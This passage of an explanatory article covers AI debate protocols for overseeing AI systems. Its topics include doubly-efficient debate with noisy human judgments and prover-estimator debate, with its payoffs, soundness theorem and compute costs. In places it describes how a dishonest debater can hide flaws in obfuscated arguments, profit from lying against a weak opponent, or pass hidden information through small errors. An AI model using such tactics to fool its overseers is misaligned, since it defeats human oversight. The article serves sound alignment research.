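The same paper has a version that repeatedly halves the computation and moves to the half Bob disputes. Obfuscation does no harm there, because Bob can run both halves and see which is wrong. Recursion is dangerous only when the debaters can't work out the answers to the subclaims.

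Computer scientists have long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their methods need the exact code of the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. Nobody has such code for human judgment, which a protocol can only query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single provers become false when a computation includes such queries. Debate uses a second debater because competition between the two makes up for the missing code.

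During training, only the judge's questions go to real people. The debaters also need human judgments at every step, but they predict these from what they have learned. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without human feedback, rather than rely on the opening answer alone. They would trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw.

### When human answers vary

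People often disagree about a question, and the same person may give different answers on different days. The 2023 paper's main result covers this by treating each human answer as a random draw.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives the debaters a plan: find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and combine their results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment. If three quarters of raters would say a study does, the accurate prediction is 75%, rather than "yes" or "no".

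Alice claims that the plan, carried out with human answers drawn at random in this way, gives the answer "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds. The debate then goes through the whole computation in order. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the earlier answers that the step depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
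3. Alice records "yes" if the result is no greater than her stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate there.

For example, if Alice says 75% and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, the result is 0.47, and she records that the study is flawed. Without the random numbers, she could state the right probability for every study and still throw out exactly the ones that hurt her case. Each debater's number comes from a separate copy, which does not know the other's number. The result is uniformly random if either debater follows the rules, so neither can control it alone.

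If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides who wins. If he stops it, the judge puts the disputed question to human raters many times and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's stated probability. She loses if the two are too far apart in either direction. For example, if she said 75% but 95% of raters see a flaw in the study, Bob wins even though most raters agree with her.

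These probabilities describe how people's answers vary, not a debater's ignorance about where a flaw is, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can estimate each one accurately. They acknowledge that this assumption may overstate AI systems' abilities.

### How close is close enough?

Honest debaters can't estimate a probability perfectly, so the protocol has to allow small errors. The size it can allow depends on how much the errors can add up over the whole computation.

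Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*, called the Lipschitz constant. Write *M* for the computation, *x* for the question it answers, O for the human judge and O′ for any other judge. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every *x*,

|P[*M* says yes to *x* with O] − P[*M* says yes to *x* with O′]| < *K* × δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two judges' chances of saying "yes" to any single question. For instance, if *K* is 5 and no chance differs by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than five points.

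*K* is about 1 for a plan that consists of asking one randomly chosen question and adopting the answer. It is much larger for a plan whose answer is "yes" only if 100 separate questions all get a "yes". If everyone says "yes" to every question, the plan's answer is always "yes". If the chance of a "yes" falls to 99% for each question, the chance of 100 in a row falls to 37%. A one-point drop on each question causes a 63-point drop in the plan's result, so *K* is at least 63. If 15 people are asked each question and the majority answer is used, the drop to 99% has almost no effect, and *K* is below 4.

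The protocol sets a constant *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. This *d* has nothing to do with the depth of an argument tree. The judge rules against Alice if the measured share differs from her stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, and bases the ruling on 192*d*² ln 100 samples. Two values of *K* show what this involves:

| Quantity | Formula | *K* = 1 | *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant *d* | 150*K* | 150 | 15,000 |
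| Allowance for error in an honest estimate | 1/(8*d*) | 1/1,200 | 1/120,000 |
| Gap at which the judge rules for Bob | 1/(4*d*) | 1/600 | 1/60,000 |
| Gap at which Bob stops the debate | 1/(2*d*) | 1/300 | 1/30,000 |
| Human answers needed for one ruling | 192*d*² ln 100 | 19.9 million | 199 billion |

The three gaps are sized so that the judge's check favours an honest debater. When *K* is 1, an honest Alice is almost always within 1/1,200 of the true probability, and the judge's measurement usually is too. When both are, they differ by less than 1/600, and Alice passes the check. An honest Bob stops the debate only if his own estimate is at least 1/300 away from Alice's number. Even if his estimate and the judge's measurement are each off by 1/1,200 in the directions that most help Alice, the judge still finds a gap of 1/600 and rules for Bob.

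Alice can get away with errors too small for Bob to challenge, but they barely affect the outcome. A debate with such errors runs exactly as if each of the human judge's probabilities had shifted by less than 1/*d*. By the definition of *K*, this changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use such errors to pass on hidden information without affecting who wins.

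Nobody could collect 19.9 million human answers to one question about one study. The proof's generous bounds explain only part of that number, since an ordinary statistical calculation for a share near 75%, with the same precision and a 2% chance of error, still requires about 1.5 million answers. The theorem matters because the number of answers required depends only on *K*, not on the length of the argument. That number grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For a million-step computation, *K* would have to be well below 1,000.

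### What the theorem guarantees

If the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least 60%, whatever Bob does. If it is "no", an honest Bob keeps her chance of winning to at most 40%. Both bounds hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

The margin is modest because the computation gives the right answer only about two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the margin, and about 130 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong result to roughly 1%. The honest strategy is also fixed in advance, so an honest debater does not need to know how the opponent will play.

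The result extends to problems where Alice has to come up with the solution herself. The researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn and leave the plan to Alice. She would write a plan, justify each step and carry it out, and Bob could stop the debate at any point during the justification or the execution. The guarantee still requires that a person with enough time could have checked all of this work.

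The team formalised the theorem for varying human answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, explains that the formal version covers the protocol's correctness, counts only queries to the judge as time, and leaves out memory use. It also takes its random numbers from outside the debate instead of having the debaters generate them together, and uses somewhat different constants. The computation has to be stable only on the question under debate, not on every possible question, and this slightly weaker condition makes the theorem slightly stronger.

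Irving (2023) announced the code on a Lean discussion forum in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, describing the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step". He expected later work to need several oracles, some representing machine knowledge that people lack.

### The price of leaving out recursion

Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change, for which the AI system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

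Under a standard assumption in computer science, human judgment can imitate AI reasoning with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even this increase can be far too large, because the version a person could follow might be as long as the model's training data. The honest debater's work grows with the length of that version, so in that case the guarantee would be useless in practice.

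Bringing back a little recursion could reduce how much a debater has to write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 steps that only AI systems can judge, and each of these expands into 10,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument has 100 million steps. If Alice writes only the short version and then expands the one step that Bob disputes, she writes 20,000 steps.

But even this single level of recursion makes obfuscated arguments possible again. If the short version depends on questions that neither debater can answer, Bob may have to expand every step to find the one wrong answer, which takes 100 million steps again.

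Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as correct for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a narrower class of problems. The 2023 paper left open whether a protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring an argument short enough to write out in full.

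## How does prover-estimator debate work?

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong, and she earns points if she can. Bob no longer has to find the mistake in her argument. The debate is still recursive, so Alice leaves most of her argument unwritten.

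Bob is like a bookmaker who posts odds on every claim and lets Alice bet against them. She can expect to make money only if his odds are wrong and she knows in which direction.

Brown-Cohen and Irving described an early form of the protocol in their June 2025 post. The rules below come from the July 2026 text by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They differ from those in the post mainly in how Bob states his probabilities and how many points Alice earns.

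### Before the first round

The debaters start with an agreed aggregator, a number of levels *d*, and a number ρ that limits how fast errors can grow up the tree. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the main claim may be off by at most ρ times ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If a few small errors could overturn an argument, it needs a large ρ.

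In Li and colleagues' version, the aggregator can also reject a list of subclaims, for example because they don't obviously settle the claim, and the debater who proposed it loses at once. This may exclude some correct arguments whose structure is hard to check, but it stops Alice from supporting her claim with unrelated subclaims.

Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives his probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw that neither debater controls then produces a "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives a small opening reward. For example, if Alice says "yes" and Bob gives "yes" a 70% chance, she receives the reward 70% of the time.

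### One round

Each round starts with a claim to which Bob has already assigned a probability. In the first round, this is the main claim.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. She breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims.
4. A second random draw picks one full set of answers from Bob's distribution, and the aggregator turns them into an answer to the current claim.
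5. Alice gains or loses points according to how far this answer is from Bob's earlier probability, and in which direction. Bob's score changes by the same amount the other way.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of answers. If Bob is sure that exactly one of two subclaims is false but can't tell which, he assigns 50% to "true, false" and 50% to "false, true". His probability for each subclaim alone, called the marginal probability, is then 50%.

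The number of combinations doubles with each subclaim, so nine subclaims have 512 and 20 have more than a million. In the proofs, Bob has to cover every combination, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the width *q* to stay constant however large the problem is. For experiments with language models, they suggest cruder ways of making estimates, such as sampling a model's answer several times or reading the probability it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

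In the 2025 rules, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim in turn, and each estimate could depend on the answers already drawn. The next round started from one of these conditional estimates. It now starts from Bob's marginal probability for the subclaim Alice picked, which isn't conditioned on the answers to the other subclaims.

In step 1, Alice has to predict how Bob will contradict himself, because she hasn't yet seen his new distribution. Until the last round, these checks only compare Bob's numbers with his own earlier numbers, not with the facts. If Bob is wrong in a perfectly consistent way, he passes all of them.

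In the last round, the claim is small enough for the judge to rule on. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high, but the judge's ruling, the only one in the debate, replaces the answer drawn from Bob's distribution.

The judge rules on a small piece of the full argument, and nobody has written out the whole. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies this piece. Since the copy doesn't know which dispute led to it, Alice can't invent evidence to suit the dispute, and her answers at all the possible endpoints must fit one consistent argument. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination used an earlier copy of a debater for a similar purpose.

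### What Alice earns

The rounds count down from *k* = *d* to *k* = 0, when the judge rules. In round *k*, Alice earns

*r*ᵏ × *a* × (*m* − *p*), where *r* = 1/ρ.

Here *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the aggregator (or, in the last round, the judge) finds the claim true and 0 if not. *a* is Alice's call, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The opening reward is *r* to the power *d* + 1. Alice's payoff is the sum of these amounts, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

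Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 20% and Alice says this is too low. She earns 0.8 times the stake *r*ᵏ if *m* turns out to be 1, and loses 0.2 times the stake if it is 0. If the claim's probability is still 20% under Bob's new distribution, her expected payoff is zero. If it is now 60%, she earns 0.4 times the stake on average, because Bob's probability has risen by 0.4. If she had called his 20% too high, she would have lost that amount on average.

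The formula has no disagreement threshold. Bob loses one hundredth of the stake for an inconsistency of one percentage point, so many small errors still count against him.

The stakes grow as the debate goes on. With ρ = 3 and six levels, the opening reward is 1/2,187. The stake is 1/729 in the first round and triples each round until it reaches 1 in the last. Alice can therefore recover from anything Bob gets away with early on, as long as she eventually catches him.

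Training uses the debaters' average payoffs, and nobody wins or loses a debate in the ordinary sense. Even when Alice's claim is true and Bob does everything right, his score is below zero because Alice still receives the opening reward. Training should make Alice honest because she earns more on average with true answers than with false ones.

### An example with nine studies

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine published studies are sound. Six of them are, so the claim is true. She makes one subclaim for each study, that it is sound, and the aggregator is a majority vote. There is only one level of decomposition, so the judge can assess any single study directly.

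The majority fails only if at least two of the six sound studies turn out to be unsound. Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the six, but he needs two to fail at once, so his error about the majority can be at most three times his error about a single study, which gives ρ = 3. The opening reward is 1/9, and the stake is 1/3 when the aggregator votes and 1 when the judge rules.

An honest Alice says Bob's probability is too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false. She then picks the study where his marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

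If Bob is truthful, he assigns a probability of 100% to the main claim and to each of the six sound studies, and 0% to each of the other three. Alice collects the opening reward of 1/9, or about 0.111. Her calls after that earn nothing because there is no error to bet against.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim only 20%. Alice's expected opening reward is then 20% of 1/9, or about 0.022, so Bob has reduced his expected loss by about 0.089. Alice says his 20% is too low, and he has to decide what to say about the studies.

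Bob can admit the truth. The aggregator then finds a majority every time, and Alice earns 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267, for the jump from 20% to 100%. The judge will agree with Bob about every study, so Alice earns nothing in the last round. Her total is about 0.289.

Bob can also try to stay consistent by saying that there is an 80% chance that two of the six sound studies are unsound, with every pair equally likely. The aggregator now finds a majority 20% of the time, as he said at the start, and Alice earns nothing on average in that round. But each study is in the doubted pair one third of the time, so Bob's marginal probability that it is sound is only 73.3%. Alice picks any one of the six and calls his probability too low. The judge rules that the study is sound, and at a stake of 1 she again earns about 0.267, which again brings her total to about 0.289.

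| Bob's strategy | Opening reward | Majority vote | Judge's ruling | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 20%, then admits the truth | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Says 20%, then doubts pairs of sound studies | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |
| Says 20%, then doubts each sound study independently | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.267 | 0.387 |

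The last row shows why Bob needs a joint distribution. If he gives each sound study a separate 73.3% chance, the aggregator still finds a majority about half the time, so he contradicts his 20% and is also wrong about the study that goes to the judge. He does better by doubting the studies in pairs, because he then stays consistent with his 20% and is wrong only about that study.

He could also admit part of the error in the first round and hide the rest among the studies. This wouldn't help him, because the stakes make an error cost the same in either place. Hiding it divides the error by three, but the stake is three times as large. If he starts by giving the true claim a probability *p*, the least he can concede to Alice on average is

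*p*/9 + (1 − *p*)/3.

This is smallest when *p* is 1, so the truth is Bob's cheapest option.

If the stakes didn't grow, Bob could profit from lying. Suppose every stake were 1/9, like the opening reward. If he said 20% and doubted pairs of studies, Alice would earn only 0.022 at the start and about 0.030 at the end, even if she were honest and her claim were true. That is less than half of what she earns when he is truthful.

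How much an honest Alice can earn also depends on how fragile her argument is. If all nine studies were sound and the aggregator accepted the claim only when all nine were, a single failure would overturn it. Then ρ would be 9, and the opening reward would shrink from 1/9 to 1/81.

### When Bob plays badly

Alice earns more against a mistaken Bob, but his mistake doesn't give her a reason to be honest. In the 20% example, she would earn even more by starting with a lie. If she answers that most of the studies are *not* sound, the opening draw agrees with her 80% of the time, which is worth about 0.089. The rules don't tie her later calls to this answer, so she can still call Bob's 20% too low and earn the same 0.267. Her total is about 0.356, compared with 0.289 for the honest answer.

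If Bob is truthful, the same lie earns Alice nothing, because the opening draw never matches her answer and Bob makes no errors for her to bet against. Honesty is then better by the full 1/9. The protocol therefore rewards Alice for true answers only when Bob's first estimate is accurate enough.

Bob is another AI system in training, so his own incentive has to produce that estimate. He gives honest probabilities because Alice can gain reward by exploiting any others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he has already adapted to her. The protocol doesn't assume that Bob can be trusted, although *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the estimator as a trusted agent.

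They also point out that developers can use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since it falls below a known level if she can't support her answers with suitable arguments. As the nine studies show, a high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is playing close to his best reply, because it could otherwise mean that Alice has found a weak opponent.

### From finding the flaw to doubting the argument

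Barnes described the older kind of debate to Filan as one debater having an argument tree in her head while the other moves down it, looking for a flawed leaf. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has the tree and also chooses the path down it, looking for flaws in Bob's estimates. Bob no longer has to choose a subclaim to dispute, a choice that an obfuscated argument made impossible for him.

In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving summed up the liar's advantage under the older rules with the question "Where is the flaw?" In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater can in effect ask the liar the same question. If Alice thinks Bob is too doubtful, she has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

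In the earlier argument with 100 necessary steps, one of them false, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. He can now express all these probabilities in one joint distribution. Every set of answers drawn from it contains exactly one false step, so the aggregator always finds the conclusion false, which matches his 0%.

Alice now has to pick a step. If she says Bob's 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false. On average she gains nothing, and the same holds if she says it is too high. Bob achieves this without any idea which step is wrong. Under a scoring rule, his doubt was rewarded only if the judge happened to check the flawed step, but here he only needs to ensure that Alice can't expect to gain by challenging his estimates.

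Alice must also be unable to find the false step. If she knew where it was, she could pick it, say Bob's 99% is too high and earn 0.99. The protocol therefore still relies on the debaters being equals, as Irving confirmed in the comments on the 2025 post. Good probabilities are also unusually easy to find in this example, since every step is equally suspect. The hard part of the theory is showing that Bob can compute good enough probabilities for any argument Alice might make.

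The size of Alice's reward also matters. In the simplified rules of the 2025 post, she received a fixed reward for correctly saying whether an estimate was too high or too low, however small the error. Taken literally, these rules would let her say that an estimate of 99% is too low, be right 99 times out of 100 and collect the full reward each time. The 2026 rules reward her in proportion to the error, so the 99 small gains balance the one large loss.

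Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's task to code review. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice must then supply enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each one. If the code is so tangled that neither of them can say where it fails, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

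Bob also can no longer make counterarguments under these rules. In the older debate about a pull request, he could say that a certain function returned the wrong value and lead the judge to the proof. Now he can only give the claim about that function a low probability. Alice will then probably pick a different subclaim, one she hopes he is less sure about, and the judge may never hear of the bug. Her false claim still earns her nothing, so the training signal is right, but someone who reads the debate afterwards may not learn what was wrong with the code. The exchange of argument and counterargument is one of the features of the 2018 proposal that Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like to restore.

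The new rules are also harder on an honest Alice. She has to know the answers to her own subclaims, since otherwise she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities to bet against. Bob may also doubt many subclaims a little without giving reasons, so she needs an argument that holds up under such doubts. Some true arguments don't, which is one reason to be cautious about how much the protocol solves. Irving, who helped design it, still said of obfuscated arguments in the 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

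## Why can an uncertain estimator defeat a false argument?

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims joined by AND. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%.

As in the earlier argument with 100 steps, Alice gains nothing on average by saying that one of these estimates is too low:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

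The same holds if she says that it is too high.

Bob's estimates also have to fit his 0% for the claim. If the ten subclaims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 35% chance that all of them were true, so he needs a joint distribution. He gives 10% to each of the ten sets of answers, out of 1,024 possible sets, that contain a single "false".

Alice can continue the debate by splitting a subclaim into ten smaller ones. Bob gave this subclaim a 90% chance of being true, so he now puts 90% on all ten parts being true and 1% on each of the ten ways for exactly one to be false. These estimates are consistent with his earlier 90% and give each part a 99% chance of being true. Each split makes his doubt about any one part ten times smaller, and Alice still has no bet worth making.

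Alice would do better with a hunch that let her pick out a subclaim that is false 20% of the time instead of 10%. By betting that Bob's 90% is too high, she would earn 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 on average. But Bob can run Alice's strategy himself and see which subclaim she would pick. If he lowers that one to 80% and raises the other nine to about 91%, the same bet earns her nothing. Even if Alice knew exactly where the flaw was, her choice would reveal it to him. She may choose differently once she sees his new numbers, so he may have to adjust them several times, but the proof shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough.

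### Indistinguishable from the truth

Bob's estimates in this example are far from the truth, since he gives the correct set of answers only a 10% chance. They still defeat a false argument because Alice can't tell, on average, whether a set of answers is the correct one or a random draw from his distribution.

This idea comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which examines what it means for a prediction about a single person to be right. The paper describes a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell the two halves apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance is wrong about every person, yet no efficient observer could distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses.

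Dwork and colleagues also describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's predictions, and the program passes if the board can't tell which. The researchers point out that a program can pass while being wrong about how the world works. That is a drawback in medicine, but Bob only has to estimate well enough that Alice can't exploit his errors.

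Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a close variant of this definition. Let *x* be a question together with the subclaims under discussion, *g*(*x*) the distribution that puts all its weight on the correct set of answers, and *h*(*x*) Bob's distribution. A test *f* looks at the question, one set of answers *z* and Bob's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every test in a given class satisfies

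|E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* from *g*(*x*)] − E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* from *h*(*x*)]| < δ.

Here E is an average over questions and the random draw of *z*. The class contains every test that a small computation can carry out with a few calls to Alice's strategy. Alice's payoff in a round is one of these tests, because it depends only on the question, the answers drawn and Bob's probabilities. So if Bob's distribution meets this condition, her payoff is almost the same as it would be if the correct answers replaced his draws.

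Bob benefits from the fact that Alice sees only his estimates for her own subclaims. Dwork and colleagues show that, for tests limited in this way, the predictor's size need only grow in proportion to the size of the tests. A tester that can also question the predictor about cases it chooses may be much harder to fool. Under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of counting certain patterns in networks, Dwork and colleagues prove that no fixed polynomial in the size and precision of these stronger tests gives a sufficient predictor size.

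### Turning Alice's tests into corrections

The proof builds Bob's distribution by repeated correction:

1. Start by giving all 2 to the power *q* sets of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that separates Bob's distribution from the truth by at least δ.
3. If there is one, add a small multiple of the test's value to each probability. If the test averages higher on Bob's draws than on the truth, subtract it instead. Then adjust the results so that they form a valid distribution again.
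4. Repeat until no test can separate the two.

With ten subclaims, each set of answers starts with a probability of 1/1,024. One useful test returns 1 if exactly one answer is "false", and 0 otherwise. The correct answers always pass it, but Bob's draws pass only about 1% of the time. Correcting for this test shifts probability equally onto the ten sets with a single "false". Changing Bob's probabilities further would require a test that favours the correct set among these ten, and neither debater can supply one.

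A simplified version of the argument shows why the corrections must end. If each correction has size δ/2^*q*, it reduces the average squared distance between Bob's distribution and the truth by at least δ²/2^*q*. This distance starts below 1, so Bob can make at most 2^*q*/δ² corrections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a bound of the same order from online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a set of numbers step by step to reduce the latest error. The method's average error has a known limit even if an adversary chooses the errors.

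Every correction moves Bob towards the truth, but he may stop far from it. In the example, he stops with 10% on the correct set of answers.

The finished Bob is a list of corrections, which he replays for each new question. For each correction, he evaluates one test on all 2^*q* sets of answers, so with up to 2^*q*/δ² corrections he makes about 2^(2*q*)/δ² evaluations. Each evaluation takes up to about *nq* steps, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, and some of these steps are calls to Alice's strategy. Together, these steps form a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations.

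Brown-Cohen and colleagues include another factor of 2^*q* for writing out the whole distribution. This factor looks avoidable, since the replay already computes the probability of every set of answers, and the 2025 version of their theorem had only 2^(2*q*).

### The soundness theorem

To bound Alice's payoff in a round, the proof replaces Bob's randomly drawn answers with the correct ones. This changes her average payoff by less than δ, because the payoff is one of the tests that Bob's distribution passes.

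When the answers to the subclaims are correct, the aggregator returns the correct answer to the current claim, so Alice is betting only on whether Bob's earlier probability was above or below the truth. Bob chose that probability in the previous round, where his distribution was also indistinguishable from the truth, so she couldn't have picked a subclaim and a direction that would earn her δ or more on average. Her total for the round is less than 2δ. In the last round the judge supplies the answer, so only the second part of the argument is needed.

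By the same reasoning, Alice's opening reward is worth at most δ more than it would be if she received it exactly when her answer was right. These allowances add up to roughly 2*d*δ over a debate of *d* levels. Bob can keep the total below any chosen amount η by making δ small enough.

This gives the soundness theorem. For every strategy that Alice might use and every η above zero, there is a Bob for whom

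Alice's average payoff < P[her answer is correct]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The estimator's circuit has size of order *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² and can call Alice's strategy at each step. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that could be checked with the judge's help, even if nobody could write the proof out in practice.

In the earlier example with nine studies, the opening reward was 1/9. If Alice answers 80% of such questions correctly, Bob can hold her average payoff to at most 0.089 plus η. Each percentage point of wrong answers lowers this limit by about 0.0011. Bob must make η small compared with the opening reward, or Alice could make up for her wrong answers by exploiting his errors.

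The theorem places no conditions on the quality of Alice's argument. The argument can be so fragile that one error overturns it, and it can rest on subclaims that nobody can answer. These flaws matter when Alice is defending a true claim, but they don't help her defend a false one.

### Why Alice has to commit first

Bob's list of corrections depends on Alice's strategy, so the theorem lets him respond to her but doesn't give him one strategy for every opponent. Suppose Bob has adapted to an Alice who hides a flaw in one of ten subclaims at random, and he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being correct. A new Alice always puts the flaw in the fourth subclaim and says that Bob's estimate for it is too high. She scores 0.9 every time until Bob adapts and lowers that estimate to 0%.

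Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then plays a best response to it. This order works for both parts of the proof. Alice can commit in advance to always telling the truth because, under the right conditions, this guarantees her a minimum payoff whatever strategy Bob plays. Bob needs to know Alice's strategy before he can construct his own.

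Li and colleagues call this technically much weaker than a guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, and Li and colleagues argue that training is less stable when each debater's best strategy depends on the other's.

The equilibrium theorem combines soundness with the minimum payoff for honesty, and needs two assumptions. The first is provability, which means that Alice has a strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim in her decomposition. The second is that this decomposition is stable for the chosen ρ. Both may fail on a very small share of questions.

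Let γ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly at equilibrium, and let α be the most that either debater could still gain by changing strategy. An honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where the 2ε allows for questions on which the assumptions fail. Bob can hold the actual Alice to the limit in the soundness theorem. Her equilibrium payoff must therefore satisfy

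(1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1) − α ≤ Alice's payoff ≤ (1 − γ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η + α.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and require α to be smaller than η. The inequality then gives γ < 5ε, so Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 1%, she is right on more than 95% of them. To guarantee 99%, ε has to be 0.2%, which makes the bound on Bob's circuit 25 times as large as it is when ε is 1%.

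### What Bob's computation costs

Recursion doesn't help Bob if making his estimates takes more computation than checking the whole argument. The factor 2^(3*q*) doesn't grow with the size of the problem, because the width *q* stays fixed, but it can be large from the start. With nine subclaims per step (*q* = 9), it is 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

The circuit's size is proportional to 1/η², which equals ρ^(2(*d*+1))/ε² in the equilibrium theorem and so grows with *d*. Each extra level multiplies Bob's computation by about ρ² and the number of leaves in the full tree by *q*. For large *d*, Bob's bound can be smaller than the number of leaves only if ρ is less than the square root of *q*.

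For arguments with nine subclaims, this depends heavily on the aggregator and on how many subclaims are true:

| Argument | ρ | Bob's cost per extra level | Full tree per extra level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine subclaims must be true | 9 | × 81 | × 9 |
| Majority vote, six of nine true | 3 | × 9 | × 9 |
| Majority vote, all nine true | 1.8 | × 3.24 | × 9 |

In the second row, Bob always needs more compute, because both amounts grow at the same rate and his starts far higher. In the third row, he eventually needs less, and in very deep trees his compute grows roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. If we count only 2²⁷ and the power of ρ, he first needs less at 20 levels, when the tree has about 10¹⁹ leaves. If we also include the remaining factors for a full debate, with a question of 1,000 bits and an ε of 1%, this happens only at 49 levels and about 10⁴⁷ leaves. These figures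 are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but no debate of that size could be run. A wider tree doesn't solve the problem. If 99 subclaims are all true and the majority decides, ρ is only 1.98, but 2^(3*q*) is more than 10⁸⁹.

Much of this overhead may come from the method of proof. Cryptographers face a similar task when they simulate a few bits of leaked information well enough to fool an attacker, and their bounds have also contained large exponential factors. The simulator in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) has size proportional to 2^(5ℓ)/ε² for ℓ leaked bits, where ε is the attacker's allowed advantage.

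*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) gives a much better bound. For ℓ-bit outcomes and tests of size *T*, the simulator has size on the order of *T*ℓ/ε² + 2^ℓ · poly(ℓ, 1/ε). The exponential factor is now added to the size needed to run the tests instead of multiplying it, even though the tests have access to the simulator's probabilities, as Alice has to Bob's. Hu and Vadhan don't discuss debate, but if their method carries over, Bob might need far fewer calls to Alice, and the factor 2^(3*q*) would not be inherent in the problem.

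Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted a poor dependence on *q* to avoid a dependence on model size. The complexity of an earlier algorithm for the same task grows only in proportion to 2^*q*, but it also depends on the number of possible strategies, which for neural networks adds a factor about as large as the number of weights. Their bound is on the number of calls to Alice and doesn't include this factor. Hu and Vadhan's bound doesn't include it either.

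There is probably a limit to how much Bob's compute can be reduced. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* that a predictor can't in general be more efficient than the tests it has to fool. This suggests that a Bob much weaker than Alice would fail against some strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large his circuit must be when ρ stays fixed.

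Recursion can also reduce the number of debates needed for training. If Bob picks subclaims at random under the older rules, a liar with one hidden flaw loses only once in *q*^*d* debates. In prover-estimator debate, honesty raises Alice's average payoff by an amount of order 1/ρ^*d*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that about ρ^*d* debates are enough for a useful training signal. With nine subclaims, six levels and a ρ of 1.8, that is 34 debates instead of 531,441. The real number may be higher, because payoffs in the last round can vary by much more than the average difference that training has to detect.

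### An existence proof about averages

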